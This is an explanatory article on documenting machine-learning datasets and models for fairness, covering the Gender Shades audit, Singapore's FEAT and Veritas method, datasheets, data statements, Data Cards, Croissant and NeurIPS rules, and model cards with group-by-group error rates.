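# Documenting machine-learning models and datasets for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics

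## Fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics, and the case for documentation

In machine learning, documentation is a structured written account of a dataset or model that covers its purpose, how it was made, how well it works and for whom, and where it should not be used. Since 2018, researchers, companies and lawmakers have asked the makers of datasets and models to publish such accounts. The practice grew out of a research field called FATE, short for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics.

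A dataset is a collection of examples, such as photographs of faces, often with a label on each that gives the right answer ("female", "male"). A developer runs a training procedure that uses the dataset to adjust the numbers inside a program until its outputs mostly match the labels. The resulting program is the trained model. To estimate how the model will do on new cases, the developer tries it on a test set, which is a batch of examples kept out of training. A benchmark is a public test set that many developers share. Deployment means using the model on real people or tasks, and the deployer is often a customer who had no part in building it.

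### Three face classifiers and their averages

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered software that classified faces in photographs as male or female. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft Research tested whether the three products worked equally well for everyone.

Buolamwini and Gebru needed new photographs because the people in two existing benchmarks mostly had lighter skin. When they labelled the images by skin type, lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of IJB-A, a US government set, and 86.2% of Adience. Only 4.4% of the people in IJB-A, 22 out of 500, were darker-skinned women. So they collected the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries have many women in parliament, and skin types differ greatly between the African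 and European ones. A dermatologist determined each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, a standard medical classification. The researchers counted the three lightest types as lighter and the other three as darker.

The table gives the percentage of faces that each product misclassified.

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
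|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought all three products worked acceptably. IBM's product misclassified more than a third of the darker-skinned women and almost none of the lighter-skinned men. Older benchmarks would have hidden most of this, because when darker-skinned women are 4.4% of the faces, an error rate of 34.7% among them lowers the overall score by only about 1.5 percentage points.

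Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at the South African portraits alone, which were consistent and of good resolution and showed 91 lighter-skinned and 346 darker-skinned people. The gap remained, with Microsoft's product misclassifying 23.8% of the darker-skinned women and nobody else. This is good evidence that the photographs were not the main cause, but it doesn't establish what was. Darker skin may go together with face shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the training data, which the vendors did not disclose. The figures describe products from 2017 and are no guide to what the same companies sell today.

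A customer would have had very little warning from the vendors' descriptions. Microsoft conceded on its reference page that its algorithms "may not always be 100% precise", and Face++ disclaimed any warranty of accuracy in its terms of use. None of the three vendors reported results on an existing gender benchmark or explained whether its labels referred to biological sex or to gender identity.

The software also gave no sign of these errors while running. Microsoft's and Face++'s products returned only a label, with no confidence score. IBM's added a score between 0 and 1, but for darker-skinned women, whom it misclassified a third of the time, the scores were mostly between about 0.75 and 1.

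A model may be unreliable outside its original setting because its test score is an estimate only for cases like those in the test set. An image classifier will return an answer for any picture, including kinds that nobody tested it on. Buolamwini and Gebru give the example of networks that researchers trained to detect melanoma from images about as accurately as experts. Without a dataset that records skin characteristics, nobody can measure how accurate such a system is for people with different skin. A clinic with mostly dark-skinned patients could buy a system that misses cancers and find nothing odd in its output. A model's faults also carry over when developers build it into another system. Word2Vec, a widely used program that turns words into numbers, completed the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker", and any product built on it is likely to inherit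 that association.

### What the four words mean

According to its home page, *FATE*, Microsoft Research's FATE group in New York studies the effects of AI on society, drawing on sociology, law and anthropology as well as computer science. Three of its members co-wrote the paper that proposed datasheets, documents in which the makers of a dataset answer set questions about it. The field's main conference first met in New York in February 2018 as FAT*, for fairness, accountability and transparency, and *Gender Shades* appeared in its first proceedings. According to a historical note attached to ACM FAccT's 2018 press release, the conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, in 2019 and changed its name to FAccT straight after its 2020 meeting.

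Not all writers define these terms the same way. Buolamwini and Gebru, writing about computer vision, used "transparency" to mean information on who is in the training and benchmark data. They used "accountability" to cover both reporting results by group and actively working to close the gaps. Other writers would count reporting by group as transparency too. The definitions below are broader. The first three fairly closely follow 14 principles for the financial sector from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. FIGI's *Big data, machine learning, consumer protection and privacy* reprints the principles in full.

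- Fairness: the system does not systematically disadvantage individuals or groups unless someone can justify the disadvantage. For a classifier, the usual evidence is a comparison of error rates between groups.
- Accountability: identifiable people answer for the system, both inside the organisation and to those it affects, who can question a decision, appeal against it and have it reviewed. Answering, in this sense, includes facing consequences.
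- Transparency: people outside the team that built the system can learn that it is in use, what data it draws on, how well it works and what its decisions mean for them.
- Ethics: the use itself is right, judged by standards at least as high as those for a human who made the same decision.

Singapore's principles tie ethics largely to the firm's own values and codes of conduct, so the standard is fairly low for a firm whose values and codes are poor. The ACM FAccT conference does not have "ethics" in its name, but its scope includes the broader question of whether anyone should hand a given decision to a computing system at all.

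A hypothetical case shows how fairness, transparency, accountability and ethics differ. Suppose a vendor retrains a gender classifier until it misclassifies 1% of faces in every group, and publishes those figures with a full account of the training photographs. The product is fair, judged by error rates, and it is transparent. An airport then uses it to stop passengers whose faces do not seem to match the sex in their passports. A woman whom the software wrongly flags misses her flight, and nobody at the airport or the vendor will hear her complaint, so the system fails on accountability. The airport could fix that by setting up a complaints office with the power to compensate her and change the procedure. Someone might still object on ethical grounds that an airport should not sort travellers by their faces, especially transgender travellers, and better error rates would not answer that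 objection.

### Assessments, and the Singapore method

"FATE assessment" has no standard form. The term covers almost any review of a dataset or model for fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics that produces a written result, so two organisations can both report having done one even though their work was quite different.

The closest thing to a named procedure comes from Singapore. In 2018 the Monetary Authority of Singapore issued its FEAT principles for artificial intelligence and data analytics (AIDA). Of the 14 principles, four concern fairness, two ethics, five accountability and three transparency. Gradient Institute helped turn them into a method, and its account, *Monetary Authority of Singapore*, describes the principles as aspirational. A bank could hardly have tested a credit model against them as written.

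The method came in stages from Veritas, a consortium that the authority led. By January 2021, according to Rajah & Tann's *Guidance on Assessing Responsible AI Use in Banking and Insurance Sectors*, the consortium had a procedure for fairness and had applied it to credit scoring and customer marketing. The rest followed in February 2022, when the Monetary Authority of Singapore (2022) announced five white papers by the consortium, which then had 27 members. A firm that follows them works through a checklist as it develops its software. Each principle then gets its own treatment:

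- For fairness, the firm states its fairness objectives for the system, identifies the personal attributes involved and looks for unintentional bias. A free software toolkit automates the calculation of the fairness measures.
- For ethics and accountability, the firm adds quantitative measures to the qualitative practices it already has.
- For transparency, the firm decides whether its model's predictions need explaining, how fully, and whether to staff or to outsiders.

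Members tried the method on their own lines of business. Swiss Re and Accenture, for example, applied the fairness part to insurance underwriting, and Standard Chartered, HSBC and the software firm Truera applied the transparency part to credit scoring and marketing. In 2023, a second version extended the toolkit from fairness to all four principles. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS-led industry consortium releases Veritas Toolkit version 2.0* mentions seven institutions that piloted the method within their own governance. Much of the work is filling in forms. AI Verify Foundation's *Veritas Process checklists* instructs the user to choose a type of checklist, enter details against each criterion and save the result, which the user can attach to several reports.

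This is more definite than anything else called by that name, but it is still a self-assessment, because the firm chooses the fairness objective and then measures itself against it. The principles also permit systematic disadvantage where the firm can justify it, so a lender could record a wide gap in approvals between two groups, write down a reason, and still regard the system as compliant. Someone else has to judge whether the reason is good, and the authority has sometimes done so. According to DataGuidance's *Singapore*, a regulatory notice, the authority published a review in June 2022 of whether certain institutions' policies met the fairness principles and how well those policies worked in practice.

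Singapore's authority has since set firmer expectations, issuing guidelines on managing AI risk on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions and every kind of AI, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). The parts on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls over a system's life cycle a year later, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that firms will also be accountable for AI they get from other companies. This gives banks a practical reason to want good documents from their vendors.

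### Documents, audits and impact assessments

Documents, audits and impact assessments differ in who does the work and what they examine, though people often confuse them. A document here means the maker's own description of a dataset or model. An audit is an examination by someone other than the maker. An impact assessment covers a particular use in a particular place, including who will be affected, how badly they could be harmed, and what the deployer will do about it. The deployer usually carries it out, ideally before the system goes live.

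For the face classifiers, documentation would have been a page from IBM giving its product's error rates by group. *Gender Shades* was an audit. An impact assessment would have been a study by the imaginary airport of what happens to passengers whom the software wrongly stops. Under Singapore's method, the firm both describes the system and assesses its use. The regulator's 2022 review was closer to an audit.

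None of these replaces the others. An audit does not depend on the maker's candour, but outsiders can examine only what they have access to. Buolamwini and Gebru could submit photographs and count errors, but they could not inspect the training data or change the threshold at which a face counted as male or female. They could therefore establish a large disparity but not explain it. The vendors could have supplied the missing information in a few pages. An impact assessment would have needed the same information, because a deployer can hardly judge the harm from errors without knowing how often they occur and whom they affect.

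### The argument for documentation

Advocates of datasheets, and of model cards, which are similar documents for trained models, hope that this documentation will lead to better systems and choices. Their argument has five premises.

1. Makers can state the limits of a dataset or model so that readers understand them. A buyer without statistical training should be able to tell from the document that a face classifier is unreliable for darker-skinned women.
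2. Makers will state those limits fully, including the ones that might cost them a sale.
3. Writing the limits down changes what builders do, for instance by sending them back to collect more varied photographs.
4. Reading about the limits changes which data and models people choose, and where they deploy them.
5. Outsiders such as regulators, journalists and the people a system affects can use the documents to hold makers to account.

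Some of these premises can hold even if others fail. Documentation can help buyers and regulators only if it is clear and complete, because they cannot act on a limit that the maker omitted or buried in jargon. It could still influence builders even if no outsider read it, because a team that has to report an error rate for darker-skinned women must first measure it, and may find it too high.

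## What a datasheet asks of the people who make a dataset

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), first circulated as a draft in March 2018, lists a little over 50 questions for the makers of a dataset to answer. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues intended the questions to make them think harder about how they collect and share data, which might lead them to change what they do. The completed datasheet would also tell people looking for a dataset enough to pick a suitable one and avoid misusing it.

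### The seven groups of questions

The questions are grouped by stage in a dataset's life, from the decision to create it to its maintenance after release. The table gives two or three shortened questions from each group, with the failure that an honest answer would reveal.

| Group | Question | Failure it could catch |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | For what purpose did the makers create the dataset? | Someone reuses the data for a task they do not fit |
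| Motivation | Who funded it? | A funder's interest in the results stays hidden |
| Composition | Is it a sample of a larger set, and is the sample representative? | A model learns from one region's data and fails elsewhere |
| Composition | Which subpopulations does it identify, and how large is each? | A group is so small that errors on it barely move the average |
| Composition | Does it rely on outside resources, such as links to tweets? | The links die and later users get a different dataset |
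| Collection | Did the people in the data consent, and can they withdraw? | Users inherit data that nobody agreed to give |
| Collection | Who collected the data, and what did they earn? | Badly paid work stays out of sight |
| Preprocessing and labelling | What cleaning or labelling did the makers do? | The processing removed something the new task needs |
| Preprocessing and labelling | Did they keep the raw data? | Nobody can undo a poor cleaning decision |
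| Uses | Could anything about the data lead to unfair treatment of a group? | A product works badly for people the makers knew were missing |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which people should not use it? | A buyer adopts it for a purpose the makers thought unsafe |
| Distribution | What licence or terms of use apply? | A firm builds a product on data it has no right to use |
| Distribution | Do export controls or other regulations apply? | A user breaks the law by passing the data on |
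| Maintenance | Will the makers correct errors, and how will users hear of it? | Known mistakes live on in old copies |
| Maintenance | Is there a limit on how long anyone may keep people's data? | Copies circulate after the promised deletion date |

Gebru and colleagues give a reason for each group of questions but rarely for a single question, so the right-hand column is partly inferred. Their example for preprocessing is text converted into a "bag of words", a count of the words without their order. This makes it useless for any task where word order matters.

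A less obvious case comes from one of the two sample datasheets in the appendix to "Datasheets for Datasets", which describes a collection of film reviews compiled by Bo Pang and Lillian Lee of Cornell University. Pang and Lee kept only reviews with strongly positive or strongly negative star ratings. If a developer trained a model on these reviews and then used it on ordinary customer feedback, the model's training data would have contained no lukewarm opinions. The developer might not notice this by reading the files, because each review looks normal by itself.

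### Where the comparison with electronics breaks down

The name comes from electronics, where a capacitor or any other component comes with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Engineers use these datasheets to choose parts. The comparison fits because a small defect in a part can cause serious trouble elsewhere in the finished system. A real capacitor also differs from the textbook ideal in several ways, and which of them matter depends on the circuit. Similarly, a dataset with few elderly people in it may be fine for one product and useless for another.

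But manufacturers also have standards for making and testing electronic components. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes such standards and says that close to 20,000 experts take part in the work. A figure on a capacitor's datasheet therefore comes from a known procedure that a customer with the right equipment can repeat. Gebru and colleagues had no comparable standards for datasets. There is no agreed test for whether a sample of faces is representative, and a customer has no way to check whether the people in the photographs consented, so the word "datasheet" may lead readers to trust the contents more than they should.

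Gebru and colleagues also compare datasets to drug trials, which are a closer match in some ways because they involve people. Trials that left out certain groups led to drugs that were more dangerous or less effective for patients of some ages, sexes and races. In 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration promoted a plan to make trial results available by subgroup. Drug trials, too, have an outside check that datasets lack, since the agency and an ethics board must review the evidence before a trial can start.

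### Why the questions take the form they do

The team refined the questions over about a year. They drafted a list from their own experience as researchers, tried it on two public datasets, and then gave it to product teams at two large US technology companies, sometimes helping them fill it in. This process led to several design choices.

One aim of the questions was to discourage yes-or-no answers. Most can still be answered yes or no ("Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?"), but a request for a description follows.

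Makers should also read all the questions before they collect anything, and answer each group of questions during the stage it concerns. For example, a team that reads the consent question in advance can draft a consent form and plan how people will withdraw. If the team first sees the question on the day of release, it can only answer "no", because it can hardly trace thousands of strangers to ask for their consent.

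Gebru and colleagues say that people should write the answers themselves. They accept that automation would be convenient but reject it because writing the answers is supposed to make the dataset's makers reflect while they can still change course.

An early version of the datasheet had a separate section called "Legal and Ethical Considerations", but product teams tended to avoid its questions when they were grouped together. Gebru and colleagues removed the section and spread its questions through the stages of the dataset's life, so that consent, for example, now comes up under collection. On the advice of outside lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for relevant facts instead. An engineer knows whether the team notified people, but it takes a lawyer to judge whether the notice satisfied European data protection law, and few companies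 would want an engineer's guess in a public document.

This evidence is informal, comes from two companies and includes no counts, but it is relevant to the assumption that makers will state limits fully. These teams were apparently willing to fill in a long form, yet still avoided the uncomfortable questions when they could anticipate them. Spreading the questions out probably gets more of them answered, but a reader with an ethical concern then has to look for the answers in several places.

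Gebru and colleagues tell dataset makers to omit questions that do not apply and adapt the rest to their field, rather than treat the list as a checklist. That makes sense for a form that has to cover both film reviews and medical scans. But it may make two datasheets hard to compare, and a reader cannot always tell whether the makers left out an answer because the question did not apply or because the answer would have embarrassed them.

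### What a datasheet does not establish

Gebru and colleagues state that a datasheet is not proof of what a dataset contains. If the makers write that half the faces belong to women, the reader has only their word for it. A datasheet also does not show that the data measure what they are supposed to measure, a property called construct validity. Arrest records, for instance, may be a poor measure of crime. A careful reader might notice such a problem from the makers' answers, but only if the answers are detailed enough.

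The other limits they concede are more practical:

- Makers cannot foresee every use or misuse of their data.
- Finding a bias often requires knowing people's sex, age or race, and makers may not have this information, sometimes for good reasons of privacy. Anyone who scrapes data from websites usually has no way to ask. Totals can help a little. Nobody has demographic details for each employee in the Enron emails, a widely used set of messages from the failed US energy company, but figures for the workforce as a whole are available.
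- Data that change constantly need different questions. The makers of a live stream might report the number of items per second, since there is no fixed total.
- Writing a datasheet always takes time, and Gebru and colleagues expect makers to do it only if the task fits into their existing routines.
- The answers may expose the makers' employer to legal risk, including by giving away proprietary information.

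The legal risk poses the most difficult problem for the case for documentation because it discourages candour, and a datasheet is useful only if the dataset's makers are candid. Gebru and colleagues suggest that candid makers can stand out as people who care about transparency. That is a decent incentive for a team with a good dataset but a weak one for a team whose honest answers would put customers off.

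In *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security*, Appel (2025) reviewed the research on machine-learning security and found that existing documentation standards leave security out. Tampering with training data, an attack known as poisoning, can damage every model built on that data. Appel proposes adding a security section to both datasheets and model cards.

### Labeled Faces in the Wild, from a buyer's point of view

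The other sample datasheet in the appendix describes Labeled Faces in the Wild, a set of 13,233 photographs of 5,749 people. Researchers, most of them at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, released the dataset in 2007. Gebru and colleagues wrote the datasheet themselves years later, from published sources. They chose this dataset largely because its creators had documented it so well that the answers were easy to find, which makes it a favourable case.

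Suppose a company wants to sell a camera system that recognises employees at an office door, and is considering these photographs for training and testing it. The company's engineers would learn the following from the datasheet.

The creators designed the set for pair matching, in which a program determines whether two photographs show the same person. The door system's task, identification, is harder because the system must compare each face with everyone on the staff list, which gives it many more chances to be wrong. Other researchers have developed ways to test identification on these images, so the set is still of some use here, but a good score on pair matching does not mean the system will identify staff well.

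For final results, the creators divided the test data into ten subsets. A developer trains on nine, tests on the tenth, and repeats this until each subset has been the test set once. The developer then reports the average of the ten accuracies and its standard error (their standard deviation divided by the square root of ten), which gives an idea of how far chance could have shifted the average. Neither figure shows whether the program does worse on some groups of people.

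Of the people in the set, 77.5% are male and 83.5% are White, with 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian. Only 1.57% are aged 20 or under. The original release didn't include these figures. Two researchers at Michigan State University published them in 2014, after paying crowdworkers to judge age, gender and race from the photographs. The datasheet gives gender and race separately, so the engineers still would not know how many Black women are in the set. If the proportion of women is the same among the Black people as in the whole set, Black women make up about 1.9% of it, and a product could fail badly on them and still have high average accuracy.

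The dataset's creators ran a face detector over images from online news stories, and it mostly picked out faces seen from the front. Few faces are seen from the side, above or below, and few are in very poor light. A camera mounted over a door and used on winter evenings would record faces in all of these conditions. The names come from newspaper captions and are occasionally wrong.

Nobody asked the people in the photographs for consent or told them that their faces were going into a dataset. We don't know whether an ethics board reviewed the project. The dataset has no licence, only a request to cite the original paper, and the copyright belongs to the newspapers. The company's lawyers might well rule out using the dataset for these reasons.

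The datasheet lists anything with high stakes, such as law enforcement, under tasks to avoid. It leaves readers to decide whether locking an employee out of the office counts as high stakes.

All of this is useful, and the engineers could read it in perhaps half an hour, but some of the answers are poor. The datasheet rates the risk of harm or unfair treatment as minimal because the photographs were already public. That addresses privacy but ignores what happens when a product works less well for Black women. The datasheet also says that nothing is confidential because it all came from the news, although the question about sensitive information lists racial origin as an example of what to disclose. The warning that the face detector might make systematic errors by race or gender appears only on the last page, under "Any other comments?". The people who gave these answers also wrote the questions,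 and they were working on a well-documented dataset with no product to sell, so a busy product team is unlikely to do better.

### Other formats for documenting data

Other researchers have changed the set of questions to suit particular kinds of data or reader.

Data statements cover language data. Emily Bender and Batya Friedman of the University of Washington devised them in 2017, independently of datasheets, and published them in 2018. They were worried about software that works badly for people who speak or write differently from those in its training data. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* cites two surveys of conference papers as evidence that researchers were neglecting this problem. In those surveys, between 33% and 81% of papers failed to name the language they studied, which always appeared to be English.

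Compared with a datasheet, a data statement adds:

- the exact variety of the language, such as Cantonese in traditional characters by Hong Kong writers who also speak Mandarin
- the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class of the speakers, and the same for the annotators, who are the people who label the data
- the situation in which people spoke or wrote, including the intended audience
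- a short form of 60 to 100 words, which goes into every paper that uses the dataset.

The short form is a clever addition, because many people read about results without ever visiting the page where the data are stored. The original version had no sections on suitable uses, distribution or maintenance, but most of that has since been added. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024), in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*, list 17 elements, including limitations, distribution and maintenance. They also tell makers to say when they do not know something, which removes some of the ambiguity of a blank, and suggest that an outsider interview the team to find out what its draft leaves unclear.

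A datasheet records who collected the data and how much they earned, but barely covers annotators. *CrowdWorkSheets* (Díaz, Kivlichan and colleagues, 2022) has 25 questions about them alone, covering the wording of the task, the choice of annotators, the online platform and its pay, the analysis of the answers, and later upkeep. The paper's reason for this detail is that different people label the same item differently. In one project it cites, on tweets by gang-involved young people in Chicago, annotators with ties to the community disagreed significantly with trained graduate students of social work. Makers often settle such disagreements by majority vote. If three annotators find a comment harmless and two find it threatening, the published label is "harmless", with no record of the split, so one of the questions is how the final labels relate to the individual answers.

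The worked example in CrowdWorkSheets is an imaginary set of 20,000 tweets that annotators rate for toxicity. The makers deliberately recruit people who have experienced online harassment, and record that these annotators may be quicker to call a tweet toxic. This record lets readers know about the choice, even if they object to it. CrowdWorkSheets have no questions about licences or the source of the tweets, so they can supplement a datasheet but not replace it.

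The Dataset Nutrition Label and Google's Data Cards both try to make documentation quicker to read. Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed the label in 2018, modeled on the nutrition panel on packaged food. It adds statistics that software calculates from the data, such as the spread of each variable, but contains much less than a datasheet about how and why the makers made their choices. Gebru and colleagues cite the label and an early data card that Google released with an image collection as examples of documenting less to fit existing routines.

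In the more ambitious full version of *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe two years of work at a large technology company, where they helped 12 teams write 22 cards and arrived at a template with 31 themes. Each row of a card goes from a brief summary on the left to more detail on the right, so that a manager and an engineer can use the same page. Cards should also indicate whether missing information is unknown or withheld as proprietary, which a datasheet does not require.

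Gebru and colleagues hoped that consumer advocates and the people represented in the data might also read datasheets. Pushkarna and colleagues restrict Data Cards to readers who have technical expertise or can call on it, and recommend a different kind of document for everyone else. They had reason to be cautious, because people in their studies commonly found existing transparency documents opaque. When they asked 30 of the company's own experts for examples of excellent documentation, none could give one, though they quickly gave bad examples. If that is typical, it is doubtful that makers can state a dataset's limits clearly enough for even specialist readers to understand them.

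### Croissant and the conference rules

Croissant, which appeared in 2024, is a file format for describing datasets to software. A Croissant file records a dataset's name, licence, location and internal structure in a standard layout, so that a program can find and load the data without human help. An extension adds "responsible AI" fields for the sort of information a datasheet contains.

The Croissant format matters mainly because of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, which has a separate track for papers on datasets. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues write in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* that in 2024 the track only encouraged authors to use datasheets, data statements, nutrition labels or data cards, and to supply a Croissant file. In 2025 the track made the Croissant file compulsory. It received 1,995 submissions that year, according to NeurIPS (2025), and under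 NeurIPS's *Instruction Guide* it could reject a paper without review if the file was invalid.

An author could satisfy the 2025 Croissant rule without describing the limits of the data, because the four hosting sites that the conference recommends generate the Croissant file automatically and fill in only the basic fields. Researchers later told the organisers that they wanted more responsible-AI documentation.

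The rule for 2026 is tougher. NeurIPS now requires answers in eight responsible-AI fields:

- limitations, including uses that the authors advise against
- known or suspected biases
- personal or sensitive information
- use cases, with evidence that the data measure what they should
- likely social impact
- whether any of the data are synthetic, meaning that software generated them
- earlier datasets from which this one derives
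- how people or software collected, cleaned and labelled the data.

The evidence on use cases is an advance, since "Datasheets for Datasets" disclaimed any proof of validity, and the field for synthetic data covers a topic the datasheet did not ask about in 2020. But no field covers funding, consent or maintenance, so the documentation for a set of photographs like Labeled Faces in the Wild could be complete without mentioning that nobody asked the people pictured for their consent.

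Because the hosting sites leave these eight fields blank, authors have to complete them. This roughly matches what Gebru and colleagues wanted, which was for software to describe the files and people to supply the judgement. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) explained the new rule on 4 May, two days before the deadline for full papers. Gebru and colleagues would probably like this timing less, because an author who first learned of the fields then had already finished the dataset and could no longer change how they collected it.

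It is also unclear how strictly the conference will apply the rule. The hosting guidelines warn that missing answers may be grounds for rejection, while Vanschoren and colleagues write only that reviewers will see a flag. The conference's checking tool can tell whether a file is valid and reasonably complete and whether the data load, but an answer such as "There is minimal risk for harm" would pass. The rule applies to new datasets, including synthetic ones, but NeurIPS (2026) exempts papers that only reuse existing public data, so older datasets can stay in use with whatever documentation they have.

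The main conferences on language technology put more weight on openness. Authors submit through ACL Rolling Review, a shared reviewing system, and complete a checklist covering, among other things, whether they documented the languages and demographic groups in their data and reported the basic characteristics of their annotators. The checklist refers them to data statements and datasheets for help. Answering "no" with a reason is not in itself grounds for rejection, but a paper that systematically omits both the information and the reasons will not proceed. The organisers acknowledge that authors fear being marked down for honesty about limits, and they instruct reviewers not to penalise it. Since the EMNLP conference of 2025, they have also published the completed checklist with each accepted paper (ACL Rolling Review, *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices*,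 2025). Other researchers who know the data can now read the answers, and they are better placed than any checking tool to notice when one is wrong.

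## What a model card asks, and how errors are reported group by group

A buyer cannot learn how well a model works from good documentation of its dataset alone. Two teams can train on the same photographs and end up with different error rates, partly because of choices unrelated to the data, such as how confident the program must be before it answers "yes". *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) therefore proposed a companion to the datasheet called a model card, a document of one or two pages that a developer publishes with a trained model. Nearly all of the nine people who proposed it worked at Google, including Gebru, who had moved there from Microsoft.

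Mitchell and colleagues wanted developers, above all, to report errors by group, as other industries had learned to do. Car-safety engineers introduced crash-test dummies with typically female bodies only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. US drug regulators had also come to require results by subgroup. Mitchell's team hoped that model cards would reach engineers choosing a model, policymakers, and even people seeking a remedy for harm a model had done them.

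### The nine sections

The proposal has prompts for nine sections, which developers may adapt to their model.

1. Model details: who built the model, when, which version this is, what type of model it is, the licence, and where to send questions. The version matters because a known bug may affect one release and not the next.
2. Intended use: the tasks and users that the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. One of the paper's examples is a warning not to use a model on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words).
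3. Factors: the kinds of people, equipment and surroundings that could change how well the model works.
4. Metrics: which measures of error the developer chose and why, where the threshold for a "yes" lies, and how the developer estimated the uncertainty.
5. Evaluation data: which test sets the developer used, why, and what processing they went through.
6. Training data: the same information, if the developer can disclose it. If not, the minimum is the share of each group in the data.
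7. Quantitative analyses: the results themselves, for each factor and for combinations of factors.
8. Ethical considerations: whether the model uses sensitive data or bears on matters like health and safety, who could come to harm, and what the developer did about it. Developers who cannot estimate a risk should write that they considered it and do not know.
9. Caveats and recommendations: anything left over, such as a group that was missing from the test set.

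The prompts are stricter about test data than about training data. Some test sets should be publicly available, so that a customer could in principle rerun the test. This is closer to a capacitor's datasheet than anything in dataset documentation. Test sets should also include hard cases. If a company wants a model for a workplace where most people look alike, Mitchell and colleagues suggest testing it once on people like the staff and again on children, the elderly and others who are rarely there. They accept that details of the training data may stay secret. That is realistic, but outsiders who find a disparity, as Buolamwini and Gebru did, may still be unable to explain it.

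Mitchell and colleagues also conceded that a card's accuracy depends on its writers' honesty. They thought it unlikely, at least in the near term, that anyone could standardise cards tightly enough to prevent misleading ones, and they recommended outside audits as well.

### Factors, and why combinations of groups matter

Factors come in three kinds. Groups are people who share a characteristic such as age, sex or skin type. Instruments are whatever captured the input. For a face detector, they include the camera's lens, image stabilisation and background-blurring software. Environment means the conditions of use, such as low light or humid air, in which face detection is often less accurate.

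The developer lists relevant factors, which could foreseeably affect the results, and evaluation factors, which the developer reports on. If the lists differ, the card should explain why. For example, a developer may know that skin type matters for face detection but have no test set with skin-type labels. Readers can compare the lists to see which factors the developer suspected mattered but did not test, and this is often more useful than a general disclaimer.

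Mitchell and colleagues recommend sorting people into groups using labels that people chose for themselves, or labels that the card clearly marks as someone else's perception. They also want privacy and legal experts to help decide which characteristics a developer may responsibly infer.

A card should give results for single groups, such as all women ("unitary" results), and for intersections of groups, such as older women. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw developed the underlying idea from cases like that of Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors over its treatment of Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people as factory workers. But the secretaries were White and the Black factory workers were men, so a Black woman had no chance of either job. Average error rates can mislead in the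 same way. A single figure for darker-skinned people would have hidden how much worse Face++'s product did on the women than on the men.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Two sexes, three age bands, six skin types and two kinds of lighting make 72 combinations, and a test set of 1,100 photographs would have about 15 for each. Few developers have enough data to cover them all, so they have to choose the ones that matter most for the intended use.

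### Four ways to count errors

Suppose a program decides whether the person in a photograph is smiling. A true positive (TP) is a smiling face that it labels as smiling, and a true negative (TN) is an unsmiling face that it labels as not smiling. A false positive (FP) is an unsmiling face that it labels as smiling, and a false negative (FN) is a smiling face that it labels as not smiling. A confusion matrix is a table that counts each of these four outcomes. Developers can calculate four error rates from it, and several definitions of fairness amount to making one or more of these rates equal across groups.

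| Error rate | Formula | What it measures | Fairness criterion if equal across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | FP/(FP+TN) | Share of unsmiling faces that the program calls smiling | Predictive equality |
| False negative rate | FN/(FN+TP) | Share of smiles that the program misses | Equality of opportunity |
| False discovery rate | FP/(FP+TP) | Share of "smiling" answers that are wrong | Predictive parity |
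| False omission rate | FN/(FN+TN) | Share of "not smiling" answers that are wrong | No settled name on its own; with an equal false discovery rate, conditional use accuracy equality |

If a program has equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, it satisfies a stricter criterion, equality of odds.

False positive and false negative rates are calculated among people with the same true status, while false discovery and false omission rates are calculated among people given the same answer by the program, which is usually all that a user sees. Different people care most about different rates. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of surveillance, where the people watching want few false negatives so that they miss nobody, while the people being watched want few false positives. They recommend listing all four rates on the card and stating which ones the developer prioritized.

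### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. A developer tests a smile detector on 1,000 photographs of young women and 100 of older men.

| | Young women | Older men |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 470 | 26 |
| False negatives | 30 | 4 |
| False positives | 40 | 6 |
| True negatives | 460 | 64 |
| Accuracy | 93.0% | 90.0% |
| False positive rate | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| False negative rate | 6.0% | 13.3% |
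| False discovery rate | 7.8% | 18.8% |
| False omission rate | 6.1% | 5.9% |

The program is right about 1,020 of the 1,100 photographs, so its overall accuracy is 92.7%. That figure mostly reflects its accuracy on the young women, who make up ten elevenths of the test set. If the program had done no better than a coin toss on the older men, its overall accuracy would still have been 89.1%.

The false positive rates are nearly the same across groups, so a developer who wanted to look good could report only those. But when the program labels an older man as smiling, it is wrong almost one time in five, compared with about one time in 13 for a young woman.

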